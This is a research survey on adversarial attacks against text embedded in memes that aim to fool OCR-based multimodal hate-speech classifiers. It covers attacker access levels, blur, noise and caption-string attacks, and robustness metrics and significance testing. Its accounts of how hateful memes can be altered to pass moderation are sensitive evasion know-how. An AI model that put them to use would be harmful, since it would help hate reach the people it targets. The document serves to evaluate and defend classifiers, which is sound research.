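# Adversarial Attacks on Text Embedded in Images Against Multimodal Hate-Speech Classifiers

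## How a classifier reads and judges a meme

In research on online hate, a meme is an image with a short piece of text laid over it. The image file stores the words only as pixels. Social media companies receive too many memes for people to inspect them all, so they also use multimodal classifiers, models that label a post using both its image and its text. Many of these systems first extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds text in an image and converts it to a string of characters. This step is vulnerable because slightly blurring the lettering or scattering specks over it may corrupt the string that the classifier receives while leaving the message easy for people to read.

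### Why words and picture go together

Much of the research on this problem uses a dataset that Facebook AI researchers introduced in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020). The dataset's definition of hate speech resembles Facebook's own rules. It covers direct or indirect attacks on people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, caste, sexual orientation or disability. Attacks include violent or dehumanising speech, claims that a group is inferior, calls to exclude or segregate it, and mockery of hate crimes. Attacking a terrorist organisation does not count, and neither does insulting a celebrity, unless the insult targets one of these characteristics.

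Memes are hard to classify because a meme can attack someone even when its text and image are each harmless alone. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with an example that is mean rather than hateful, in which the sentence "love the way you smell today" is printed on a photograph of a skunk. The sentence alone is a compliment and the photograph alone is harmless, but together they are an insult.

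A classifier could still do well on a carelessly built test by learning which captions tend to be hateful and ignoring the pictures. To prevent this, Kiela and colleagues added benign confounders, which are near-copies of hateful memes in which a minimal change to the image or caption reverses the label. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the caption a compliment again. Keeping the skunk but changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" turns the meme into a plain statement. A model that had learned to flag only the original caption or only skunks would wrongly flag one of these benign versions.

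Confounders make up 40% of the test set. Another 40% are memes whose hatefulness depends on the text and image together, 10% are hateful through the text or image alone, and 10% are random harmless memes. Half the set is therefore hateful, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the original experiments, a classifier that used only the text reached 62.8%, and classifiers that used only the image reached 52% to 53%. The best model with both inputs reached 69.5%, against 84.7% for trained human annotators. Models have since closed most of that gap. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.1%. Among the memes that were hateful through one part alone, nearly all were hateful through the text. This and the higher accuracy of the text-only classifier suggest that an attacker who spoils the text takes away the more informative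 input.

### From pixels to verdict

The harmless version of the meme is a photograph of roses with "love the way you smell today" in white capitals across the top. The OCR software starts with text detection, searching the picture for areas that look like writing and drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each. If detection misses a line, the software leaves it out of the text string it produces, and no later step can recover the line from that string.

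Next, character recognition software converts the pixels inside each box into characters and joins them into one string. *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023), which ran the whole chain from pixels to label, used Google's paid Vision service for both text detection and recognition and relied on its built-in image preparation. Blur and noise cause errors at this step by changing the shapes from which the software infers letters.

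Some systems then clean the string. *MemeCLIP* (2024), a paper by Siddhant Shah and colleagues that introduces a classifier and a dataset, describes removing special characters, hyperlinks, symbols and non-English characters from the OCR output. Cleaning removes much of the unwanted text, but it can also hide an error. If the OCR software misreads a letter as a symbol, the clean-up deletes the symbol and leaves a shorter, wrong word.

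A tokeniser then splits the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model replaces each piece with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes how the piece is used in language. A common word such as "smell" is usually a single piece, but the tokeniser breaks a misreading such as "sme1l" into fragments whose vectors have little to do with smelling. One wrong character can therefore remove a whole word's meaning from the classifier's input. The neighbouring words still supply context, but that may not be enough if the classification depended on the lost word.

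Meanwhile, a second branch of the system processes the picture. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, distinguish two ways of doing this. Grid features come from an ordinary image-recognition network, which summarises the picture over a regular grid. Region features come from an object detector, typically Faster R-CNN. The detector proposes rough boxes where objects may be, refines them, discards duplicates, and returns one vector for each remaining box. For the roses, it might return vectors for a bloom, some leaves and a vase. Aggarwal and colleagues fixed the number of boxes at 36 per image.

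The classifier combines the image and text features from its two branches in a step called fusion. Its last layers turn the combined features into a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a roses meme that scores 0.2 passes. If an OCR error raises its score to 0.35, the meme still passes, which is the correct verdict even though the extracted text is wrong. The same 0.15 increase would reverse the verdict on a meme that started at 0.4. Failed recognition and failed classification are therefore separate events, and studies have to measure both.

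### Early and late fusion

Late fusion judges the two parts separately and combines the results at the end. In the simplest form, one model gives the image *I* a score *a(I)*, another gives the text *T* a score *b(T)*, and the system takes the mean:

*s(I, T) = ½ [a(I) + b(T)]*

This is easy to build, but it cannot represent every way in which a caption and a picture interact. Kiela and colleagues have a second mean example, the caption "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed. Suppose a platform wants to flag both mean memes and also to pass the two memes that result from swapping the captions, on the view that a tumbleweed with a remark about smell insults nobody. The two original memes have scores that add up to

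*½ [a(skunk) + b(smell) + a(tumbleweed) + b(love)]*

and so do the two swapped memes, because they consist of the same four parts. If both originals scored above the threshold and both swapped versions below it, the first total would have to exceed the second. No choice of *a* and *b* can achieve that. (The skunk meme and its own two confounders, taken alone, give averaging no such trouble.)

Early fusion avoids this limit by feeding the text pieces and the image vectors into one network, usually a transformer, which adjusts its representation of each element based on all the others. The network can then treat "smell" next to a skunk differently from "smell" next to a rose. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), the announcement that accompanied the dataset, recommends early fusion for this reason and describes late fusion as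 easier to build but less effective on complex content.

Late fusion scored 63.2%, barely above the text-only classifier's 62.8%, while most early-fusion models scored between 65% and 69.5%. Some of early fusion's gain probably comes from better image features, because the one early-fusion model that used grid features scored 62.8%, while a similar model with region features scored 67.7%.

Papers also use these labels differently. Kiela and colleagues use "middle fusion" for joining the text and image vectors end to end and passing them to a small network, while *HateProof* calls the same design late fusion. Evtimov and colleagues use "late fusion" for averaging the features and then applying a small network. The calculation above does not cover that design.

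Evtimov and colleagues attacked models of each type and found that they failed at similar rates when only one input was under attack. Late fusion might have been expected to withstand a corrupted caption better, since a wrong string changes only *b(T)*, not *a(I)*.

### Designs that change the route of the words

Embedded text also interferes with the image branch, because the lettering covers part of the scene and adds unrelated shapes. Aggarwal, Liman and colleagues (2021), in *VL-BERT+*, therefore removed the text before extracting image features. They located it with an open-source OCR program, blacked out the boxes around it, and used inpainting software, which fills missing areas of a picture with plausible content, to approximate the original photograph. They took the idea from the system that won the Hateful Memes competition.

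In a live system of this design, the words can reach the classifier only through OCR. If the software detects the text but fails to recognise it, the image branch can't use the lettering, which might have made up for the failure, because it has been painted over. If the software fails to detect the text, it doesn't paint over it, so the letters stay in the picture but their content is missing from the string. Recognition failures did not affect *VL-BERT+*, because the organisers of the competition it was built for supplied the text of each meme. It used OCR only to find the text to erase.

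Vision-language models can read text in an image directly, without a separate OCR step. One part of the model converts the picture, including its lettering, into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these together with a written prompt to produce words. For meme classification, the reply can be a single word, "hateful" or "benign", which the model picks from the probabilities it assigns to every word in its vocabulary. In practice, a model that can read pixels may also receive the embedded text as a string, since Mei and colleagues define the input as the image plus the caption in text form. To learn how such a model copes with damaged lettering, a reader has to check whether the experiment supplied that string.

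### Attackers and their access

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that causes a wrong output without changing how people understand the input. An attack on a meme classifier can make a hateful meme pass as harmless, which is what someone evading moderation wants, or cause a harmless meme to be labeled hateful. Evtimov and colleagues tested both kinds of attack.

How much harm an attacker can do depends on the access level, meaning what the attacker knows or holds. Older work mostly assumed one of two extremes. In a white-box attack the attacker has the complete model, and in a black-box attack the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Evtimov and colleagues argue that real cases lie between these, since companies build classifiers partly from public components and public data. They describe five attackers:

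- One with full access holds the model's structure and its weights, the numbers fixed by training. This attacker can calculate which small change to each pixel pushes the score towards the wrong label.
- One with dataset access holds the training data but not the model. The attacker trains a substitute, attacks that, and relies on the altered image fooling the real classifier too.
- One with feature-extractor access holds only the component that computes image features. The attacker can adjust the skunk photograph until its features resemble those of the roses, without ever touching the classifier.
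- One with technical skill and no access works from public image-recognition models that have nothing to do with hate speech.
- One with neither skill nor access adds noise or some other distortion and hopes.

The feature-extractor case can arise in practice because region-feature detectors take a lot of computation to train, so developers often use a public one unchanged. They usually retrain grid-feature networks, however, along with the rest of the classifier.

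In *HateProof*, Aggarwal and colleagues assume attackers near the bottom of this scale, who know that the classifier uses words and pixels but have no technical expertise beyond using the internet. This plausibly describes an ordinary user trying to get a post past moderation. However, the results don't show whether a classifier that withstands random specks would also withstand an attacker who can compute where to put them.

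### Three places to attack

A text-region attack changes pixels in or around the embedded text. On the roses meme, an attacker might blur the white capitals or add black and white dots inside their bounding box. *HateProof* tests both edits, and a third that adds the word "LOVE" in tiny type at a random place in the picture. The third fits the category loosely, since the word may not be near the caption, but it is included here because it also works through the OCR software, which picks up the extra word and adds it to the string.

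A whole-image attack changes pixels across the full picture, including the lettering. *HateProof* uses dots over the entire image, a newspaper-print effect, and a jitter that swaps pixels, while Evtimov and colleagues use computed perturbations. In *HateProof*, Aggarwal and colleagues ran OCR again on each altered picture, so a whole-image attack can corrupt the text string as well as the image features. Evtimov and colleagues held the text constant while they changed the image, so their image-attack results reflect damage only to the image branch, even where the perturbation covered the caption.

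A caption-string attack edits the text passed to the classifier and leaves the image unchanged. Evtimov and colleagues inserted emojis, swapped letters for look-alike characters, introduced typing errors and split words. *Rainbow Noise* (Tong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used typing errors, character edits chosen to raise the model's error, fixed nonsense phrases chosen to mislead it, and translation into another language and back. Such experiments are easy to run and isolate the text branch, but they do not show that any change to the pixels would make OCR software produce the edited string. A typing error may resemble a recognition error, but a fluent paraphrase does not, so an attacker who wanted one on the meme would have to rewrite the caption.

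### The condition of legibility

Altering a meme counts as an attack only if people can still read the message. Erasing the caption would defeat any classifier, but it would also make posting the meme pointless. Evtimov and colleagues require altered memes to keep their original meaning in the judgement of human users, and Aggarwal and colleagues also aim to preserve the message.

For pixel changes, the condition can be tested by showing people the altered picture and seeing whether they can read it. For caption strings, it depends on what the string represents. If it represents a faulty OCR reading of an untouched picture, people never see it, so even gibberish meets the condition. If it represents words printed on the meme, people see every misspelling. Evtimov and colleagues take the second view. In most of their tests, they capped the number of edits and inferred from the cap that readers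 would still understand the text. Their heaviest setting had no cap, and they concede that it breaks their own rule and serves only as an upper bound. Some of the strings in *Rainbow Noise* would also fail the condition on this view. In the example that Tong and colleagues print for the targeted character edits, random letters replace whole words, and no reader could recover the sentence.

### Four datasets

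Most experiments on attacked memes use four collections, which differ in subject and in where the supplied text comes from. The source of the text matters more here than in ordinary research on hate speech.

| Dataset | Memes | Subject | Source of the transcriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 10,000, plus 2,000 in a later test set | Hate against protected groups | Text that annotators entered in a meme-building tool |
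| HarMeme | 3,544 | COVID-19 and US politics | Google Vision OCR |
| MAMI | 10,000 | Misogyny | Google Vision OCR |
| PrideMM | 5,063 | The LGBTQ+ movement | Google Vision OCR, then automatic cleaning |

Annotators reconstructed the memes in the first collection by laying the captions of real posts over licensed stock photographs. They corrected an initial OCR reading as they worked, so the recorded text is in effect a reference transcription, made or checked by people. Kiela and colleagues chose this method partly to keep OCR noise out. They also discarded memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful without any picture. That suits a test of multimodal reasoning, but it removes the cases in which one misread word would be most likely to decide the verdict. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, describes a later test set, which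 is why some papers give the total as 12,000.

HarMeme consists of memes that people shared online. Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues collected them for *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (2021), mainly through Google image search and from public Instagram pages. They labelled the memes for harm, which is a wider category than hate. For example, a meme that compares news channels to state censors is harmful by their definition but not hateful. Later studies usually merge "very harmful" and "partially harmful" into one class and call it hateful, so their results on HarMeme are partly about political mockery. Pramanick and colleagues also discarded memes with blurred or incomplete text, which makes the collection more legible than the posts it was drawn from.

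MAMI's memes come from Twitter, Reddit, meme-making sites and forums hostile to women, and half of them are misogynistic. PrideMM covers 2020 to 2024 and takes its memes from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. *MemeCLIP* notes that PrideMM's text may still contain stray characters after cleaning.

The text supplied with HarMeme, MAMI and PrideMM is OCR output, so "clean" results on these datasets already reflect any mistakes Google's software made on the unaltered images. Calculating the true recognition error rate would require transcribing the memes by hand. Hateful Memes supplies the text needed for that calculation, but annotators typeset its captions with a single tool over stock photographs.

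## How robustness is measured

OCR can fail without changing the classifier's decision, so researchers testing altered memes need to measure OCR errors and classifier performance separately. They also need to compare the same memes before and after the change and check that people can still read them.

### Errors in the extracted text

Researchers compare the OCR output with the human-checked reference text. They count the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn one into the other, a count called the Levenshtein distance. Each edit substitutes, deletes or inserts one character. The character error rate (CER), in the form that *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) gives, divides the count by the length of the reference text:

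*CER = (S + D + I) / N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and *N* is the number of characters in the reference text, including spaces. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words.

Suppose an image contains the words "good morning everyone" and the OCR software returns "gocd mornng everyone". The software has substituted one letter and dropped another in a 21-character text, so the CER is 2/21, or 9.5%. Two of the three words are wrong, so the WER is 2/3, or 67%. The WER is usually higher than the CER, as *Text Extraction and Retrieval from Smartphone Screenshots* (2018) points out, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) repeats a rule of thumb from newspaper digitisation that counts a CER of 1–2% as good, 2–10% as average and anything higher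 as poor. By that rule the greeting's CER is average, even though the software misread most of the words. The WER is often the better guide for a classifier that looks up words in a fixed vocabulary, but neither rate shows whether the classifier's verdict depended on the misread word.

Inserted words complicate both rates. If an attacker adds a tiny "love" to the picture and the software returns "good morning everyone love", the output contains five extra characters, counting the space. The CER is 5/21, or 24%, even though the software read the caption perfectly. With enough insertions, the rate exceeds 100%. *A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (2014) gives a version that divides by the length of the longer string, so it cannot exceed 100%. Here it is 5/26, or 19%. Reporting insertions separately is more informative because it distinguishes an added word from a damaged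 caption.

Capital letters can also distort the result. If the software returns "GOOD MORNING EVERYONE" and the reference text is in lower case, a strict count finds 19 errors in 21 characters. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) therefore reports the rates both as they stand and with case and punctuation ignored. It also warns that some researchers make their results look better by leaving difficult characters out of the count. For a meme classifier, a sensible rule is to ignore only the differences that the classifier discards, such as case if it converts all text to lower case.

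Many memes have one line at the top and another at the bottom, and the software may return them in the wrong order. The output "everyone good morning" has a WER of 2/3, the same as the misreading above, although every word is right. An order-independent WER, which compares only the two collections of words, is zero here.

Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels (2026), in *The Character Error Vector*, study a related problem on newspaper pages, where software may miss a block of text or capture it twice. They run text recognition once on the correct text regions and once on the regions the software detected. Errors in the first run come from recognition alone, while the second run adds errors from bad detection. The same comparison on a blurred meme would show whether the software had misread the caption or never found it. But their error measure compares how often each character occurs and assumes hundreds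 or thousands of characters, so it does not suit a 21-character caption.

### Scores for the verdict

A classifier that labels memes as hateful or harmless can be right or wrong in two ways each. With "hateful" as the positive class, a true positive (*TP*) is a hateful meme that it flags and a false negative (*FN*) is one that it misses. A false positive (*FP*) is a harmless meme that it flags, and a true negative (*TN*) is one that it passes. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts:

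*Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)*

Precision is the share of flagged memes that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful memes that the classifier flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

*Precision = TP / (TP + FP)*

*Recall = TP / (TP + FN)*

*F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)*

Swapping the roles of the two classes gives an F1 score for harmless memes, and macro-F1 is the average of the two:

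*Macro-F1 = ½ (F1 for hateful + F1 for harmless)*

Macro-F1 is useful when one class is much larger than the other. About 26% of the memes in HarMeme count as hateful when researchers merge its two harmful classes. A classifier that labeled every meme non-hateful would be 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 42% because its F1 score for hateful memes would be zero.

Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two formulas. The first averages the F1 scores of the classes. The second averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. If a test set has 500 hateful and 500 harmless memes, and a classifier flags only 50 memes, all of them hateful, the first formula gives 44% and the second gives 64%. A successful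 evasion attack produces this pattern, in which most hateful memes go undetected and the few flags that remain are correct, so a paper has to state which formula it uses.

All of these scores depend on the threshold above which the system flags a meme. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half:

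*AUROC = (W + ½ T) / (P × Q)*

*P* and *Q* are the numbers of hateful and harmless memes, *W* is the number of hateful–harmless pairs in which the hateful meme scores higher, and *T* is the number of tied pairs. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the classifier does no better than random guessing.

Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it can hide a successful attack. Take two hateful memes with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, two harmless ones with 0.45 and 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers all four scores by 0.2, the second hateful meme is classified as harmless, but the AUROC is still 1 because the order is unchanged. If the attack alters only the hateful memes, their scores become 0.7 and 0.4, one of the four hateful-harmless pairs is now in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. The second case is closer to evasion on a platform, where people who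 post harmless memes have no reason to degrade their own captions. Researchers therefore have to state which memes they altered.

### Comparing clean and attacked memes

Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 clean memes correctly. An attack makes 120 of these wrong and, by accident, makes 40 others right.

| | Correct after attack | Wrong after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when clean | 580 | 120 |
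| Wrong when clean | 40 | 260 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 62%. This is a drop of 8 percentage points, or 11.4% in relative terms, so "an 8% drop" would be ambiguous.

Evtimov and colleagues used the flip rate, which leaves out memes that the classifier already got wrong:

*Flip rate = (correct when clean and wrong after attack) / (correct when clean)*

Here the rate is 120/700, or 17.1%, twice as large as the drop in accuracy because it ignores the 40 accidental corrections. Other fields define a flip differently. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) counts any change between right and wrong, in either direction, as a share of all items. By that definition, the example's rate is 160/1,000, or 16%.

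Two further measures come from Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations*, a study of models that search for videos from a written description. With *C* for the clean score and *A* for the score after the attack, both in percent:

*Absolute robustness = 1 − (C − A) / 100*

*Relative robustness = 1 − (C − A) / C*

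In the example, absolute robustness is 0.92 and relative robustness is 0.886. A value of 1 means no loss, and a value above 1 means the model did better on the altered items than on the originals. The 100 in the first formula is meant for accuracies in percentages. Tong and colleagues kept it but wrote accuracies as fractions, so their absolute robustness values all lie above 0.999.

Relative robustness also overstates how well a classifier with only two labels withstands an attack. On a balanced test set, a model that falls from 70% to 50% accuracy is no better than chance, yet its relative robustness is 0.71. The problem is slight in video search, where a random guess almost never finds the right clip. For memes, it helps to measure accuracy in points above chance. The classifier in the earlier example fell from 20 points above chance to 12, so it kept 60% of its advantage.

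### Missed hate and false alarms

None of these summaries shows which kind of error increased. Suppose that half of the 1,000 memes are hateful and that the classifier originally gets 350 right in each half. Suppose also that the attack lowers scores across the board, so that all 120 new errors are hateful memes that now pass and all 40 corrections are harmless memes that it no longer flags. Two rates describe the change:

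*Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)*

*False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)*

The miss rate rises from 30% to 54%, while the false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 22%. Accuracy drops by only 8 points, which hides the 24-point rise in missed hate. If the attack had raised scores instead, the same drop in accuracy could have come entirely from false alarms.

Missed hate reaches the people it targets, while a false alarm may remove an innocent user's post. Different attackers also care about different errors. Someone evading moderation cares only about misses, so the flip rate among hateful memes (120/350, or 34%) describes their chance of success better than the overall flip rate of 17.1%. Separate rates are also easier to apply to a platform, where hateful posts are likely to be a much smaller share than in a balanced test set.

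### Two paths from the caption to the verdict

An attack on the text region can change the classification in two ways. If someone blurs the caption on the roses meme, the OCR software may return the wrong words. The blur also changes the features that the image branch computes from that part of the picture, and specks of noise may even lead an object detector to draw its boxes elsewhere. When an experiment runs the whole system on the altered file, as in *HateProof* by Aggarwal and colleagues, a fall in accuracy could come from either path. Better OCR can correct only the extracted text, not the image features.

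A two-by-two test would separate an attack's effect through the OCR text from its effect through the image. The test is proposed here, and none of the meme studies discussed so far ran it in this form. The experimenter runs OCR on the clean and attacked versions of each meme, then has the classifier judge all four combinations of string and image. The accuracies below are invented to show the calculation.

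| | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| String from the clean image | 78% | 75% |
| String from the attacked image | 72% | 66% |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are the usual before-and-after results, with a total drop of 12 points. The other two cells pair a string with an image that did not produce it, which would never happen in a live system. Their purpose is to change one path at a time. The corrupted string alone costs 6 points and the altered image alone costs 3. The remaining 3 points are an interaction, a loss that appears only when both paths fail:

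*Interaction = total drop − drop from string − drop from image*

A positive interaction suggests that the classifier had been using each input to compensate for damage to the other, while a negative one would suggest that damage to either input causes errors on many of the same memes, so damaging the second adds few new errors. Positive interactions occur in related systems. In one case that Schiappa and colleagues report, adding an irrelevant phrase to the description left relative robustness at 1.00 and compressing the video left it at 0.98, but doing both reduced it to 0.89.

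A third row, using the reference text, would show how much accuracy perfect OCR could recover. If accuracy with the reference text and the attacked image were 76%, better OCR could recover at most 10 of the 12 lost points. The experimenter could also apply the same blur to a patch of equal size away from the caption. If the image path lost just as much accuracy, the cause would be general damage to the picture rather than to the lettering.

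Tong and colleagues crossed caption edits with unrelated image noise, which does not measure the same thing because their edited strings did not come from the altered pictures. If a system paints over the embedded text before it computes image features, OCR affects the image path too, so the painted-over picture has to count as part of the image in the test. The test cannot be run on a vision-language model that receives no separate string, because there is nothing to swap.

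### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another equally good sample would give a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as random draws from a much larger population. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a measured accuracy *p* on *n* items, is then:

*SE = √[p (1 − p) / n]*

The HarMeme test set in *HateProof* has 354 memes. At 78% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 354), or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 74% to 82%.

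The formula applies to accuracy, which is an average over memes. Macro-F1 is not such an average, so researchers can estimate its error by bootstrapping. They draw 354 memes from the original set thousands of times, allowing repeats within each draw, and measure how much macro-F1 varies across the draws.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Miller shows that groups of related questions can violate this badly, and on one reading test the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Hateful Memes may also violate the assumption because it contains near-copies of the same meme with opposite labels, but there the simple formula could overstate the standard error. A classifier that ignores the picture gives both copies the same label and gets exactly one right, so its results within the pair are negatively correlated.

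### Testing a before-and-after difference

To test whether an attack had any effect, it would be wasteful to treat the clean and attacked accuracies as two independent results. The same memes appear in both, and a meme that is easy when clean usually remains easy. In the example with 1,000 memes, combining the two standard errors as if they were independent gives an error of 2.1 points for the 8-point drop. With *b* for the memes that became wrong and *c* for those that became right, the formula for paired results, which follows from the variance that Kübler and colleagues derive, is:

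*SE of the drop = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n*

This gives 1.2 points, so the 95% interval for the drop narrows from about 4–12 points to about 6–10.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare classifiers on paired data. It uses only the items whose result changed:

*χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)*

If the attack made no difference to accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the example it is 80²/160, or 40, a value that chance alone would very rarely produce. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) applies the same test to medical prompts, to check whether changing a prompt altered how often the people or models judging it agreed.

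The same drop in accuracy can be strong or weak evidence depending on how many verdicts changed. Suppose accuracy on 354 memes falls by 11 memes, or 3.1 points. In an unpaired comparison, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the drop could be chance. If 11 verdicts became wrong and none became right, McNemar's statistic is 11, and the drop is clearly more than chance. If 31 became wrong and 20 became right, the statistic is only 2.4, and the drop could be chance. For counts this small, Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test, which calculates the probability directly, as for a series of coin tosses. Their version tests only for losses, so interpreting improvements as well requires the two-sided version.

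Readers cannot run this test if a paper reports only the two accuracies. If it also reports the flip rate and the number of memes, they can work out *b* and *c*. The one significance test in *HateProof* was unpaired and compared the clean performance of different models.

Studies with small test sets may miss real effects. For two language benchmarks, Card and colleagues estimated the smallest difference that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting. It was 5.3 points for the benchmark with 147 items and 1.6 points for the one with 1,725. They add that small studies tend to overestimate the size of the significant differences they find. Testing many attacks can also produce false positives. *HateProof* has 81 combinations of attack, model and dataset, and if none of the attacks had an effect, about four combinations would still be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance.

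Vision-language models add another source of variation because they may give different answers to the same meme. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates this prediction noise from the data noise caused by the choice of test items. For a set of 164 programming questions, Wang calculated that an unpaired comparison needed a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. When the reply is a single word, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to the correct word instead of sampling an answer.

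Repeating the clean test is a useful control. Kübler and colleagues note that rounding errors in the hardware can change answers between runs, even when the settings should make them identical. If 3% of correct verdicts flip between two clean runs, a 5% flip rate under attack is much weaker evidence that the attack had an effect. An attack that places its specks at random needs repeating too, with the specks in different positions each time.

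### Severity and legibility

Most pixel attacks can be made weaker or stronger. Schiappa and colleagues applied each visual change at five levels of severity and averaged the resulting robustness scores. An average makes models easy to rank, but it can hide a sudden failure. A model with relative robustness of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 at the five levels has almost the same average as one that scores 0.77 at every level. An attacker can choose the level, and would choose the strongest one at which people can still read the caption, so the score at that level matters more than the average.

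The settings of different attacks are not directly comparable. Level 3 blur and level 3 noise may not be equally hard to read, and a blur that destroys small letters may barely affect large ones. Plotting the classifier's accuracy against the character error rate (CER) of the OCR software would put attacks on a common scale of text damage. Plotting accuracy against human reading errors would show how much it falls as the text becomes harder for people to read.

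Measuring human reading errors requires readers who have not seen the original memes, because anyone who already knows a caption can recognise it in a blurred version. Each reader sees one version of a meme and types the words, which the experimenter scores with the same CER and WER formulas used for the OCR software. The test must include clean memes, since people make typing mistakes on them too. The time allowed also affects the result, because a caption that someone can work out in thirty seconds may be unreadable to a person scrolling past it.

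An attack can change a meme's meaning even when people can still transcribe its text correctly. An added word can change the tone of a joke, and heavy noise can obscure the object that the caption refers to. A second group of people therefore has to label the altered memes as hateful or harmless. If their label differs from the original, the classifier's changed prediction may not be an error.

Published studies often assume legibility instead of testing it. Schiappa and colleagues write that people can easily filter out noise and blur, and illustrate this with example pictures. *HateProof* does not describe a test with readers.

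A reader test allows the flip rate to be calculated only for memes that people can still read after the attack. In the example, 700 memes were classified correctly when clean. If people can still read 600 of them after the attack, and 90 of those 600 flip, the flip rate among readable memes is 90/600, or 15%, compared with 17.1% overall. The other 30 flips come from memes that the attack made unreadable to people.

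## Tests of character recognition alone

Researchers can test OCR software without a classifier by giving it damaged text and comparing its output with the reference text. Most of these tests use printed pages, computer-rendered words or street signs. They show where recognition goes wrong and how far an attacker can control the result, but not how often a hateful meme would pass as harmless.

### How damage becomes a wrong string

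Damage can cause a failure before recognition begins. Text detection relies on the contrast between lettering and background, so white capitals over a pale sky or a busy crowd may get no bounding box. A badly placed box can also cause errors. On a newspaper page examined by Bourne and colleagues, one box covered several columns, and the open-source OCR program PaddleOCR recognised the words but returned them in the wrong order, making the text unusable. In a test by Liang, Ying and colleagues (*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, 2026), another OCR program, MinerU, drew a single box around the entire image and scored below 10%.

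Inside the box, blur mixes dark and light pixels, so thin strokes fade and break while the gaps between neighbouring letters fill in. Salt-and-pepper noise changes the shapes of letters by turning random pixels black or white. A black speck can close the opening of a "c" and make it look like an "o", and white specks can erase the bar of an "e" and leave a "c". Some engines convert every pixel to black or white before recognition, so if the contrast is low, letters and background may both end up white.

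Many modern engines read a line of text without first cutting it into letters. A neural network moves along the line and, for each narrow slice, assigns a probability to every character in its alphabet and to a "blank", which stands for no character. The software then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the training method built on this rule.

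The rule makes some errors more likely. To return "smell", the software needs a blank between the two l's, and if blur fills that gap, the software may merge them and return "smel". A faint letter can disappear. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) found that deleting a letter took smaller changes to the image than replacing or inserting one, because the network labels fuzzy letters as blanks.

Engines also confuse letters on undamaged text. Khan, Ab Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters*, rendered random strings in ten fonts on clean backgrounds and ran three engines on them. Confusion between similar-looking characters made up 41% of the errors, and confusion between numbers and letters another 24%. The most common mistake was reading a capital "I" as "1", "l" or a vertical bar. Engines can also misplace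 the boundaries between letters, reading "rn" as "m" or "cl" as "d". Blur probably makes both kinds of error more frequent, since it removes the small details that distinguish these shapes.

Engines may also replace a damaged word with a more familiar one, because in training they learn which letter sequences are common. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, found that every method they examined for reading lettering in photographs, such as shop signs, did better on words from its training vocabulary than on unfamiliar ones. According to *CLIPTER* (2023), this reliance on vocabulary is greatest for low-quality or distorted text. Liang and colleagues scrambled words on clearly printed pages and ran DeepSeek-OCR on them, which generates text with a language model. It turned "ayreadl" back into "already", which would be useful if the scrambling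 were damage. But it turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected", and changed the invented name "Squeaker" to "Square".

Gardella et al. (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, distinguish recognition errors, such as mistaking an "e" for a "c" in a degraded image, from hallucinations, in which the system returns a plausible word with no visual basis. Hallucinations are harder to catch because there is no garbled word to reveal the mistake.

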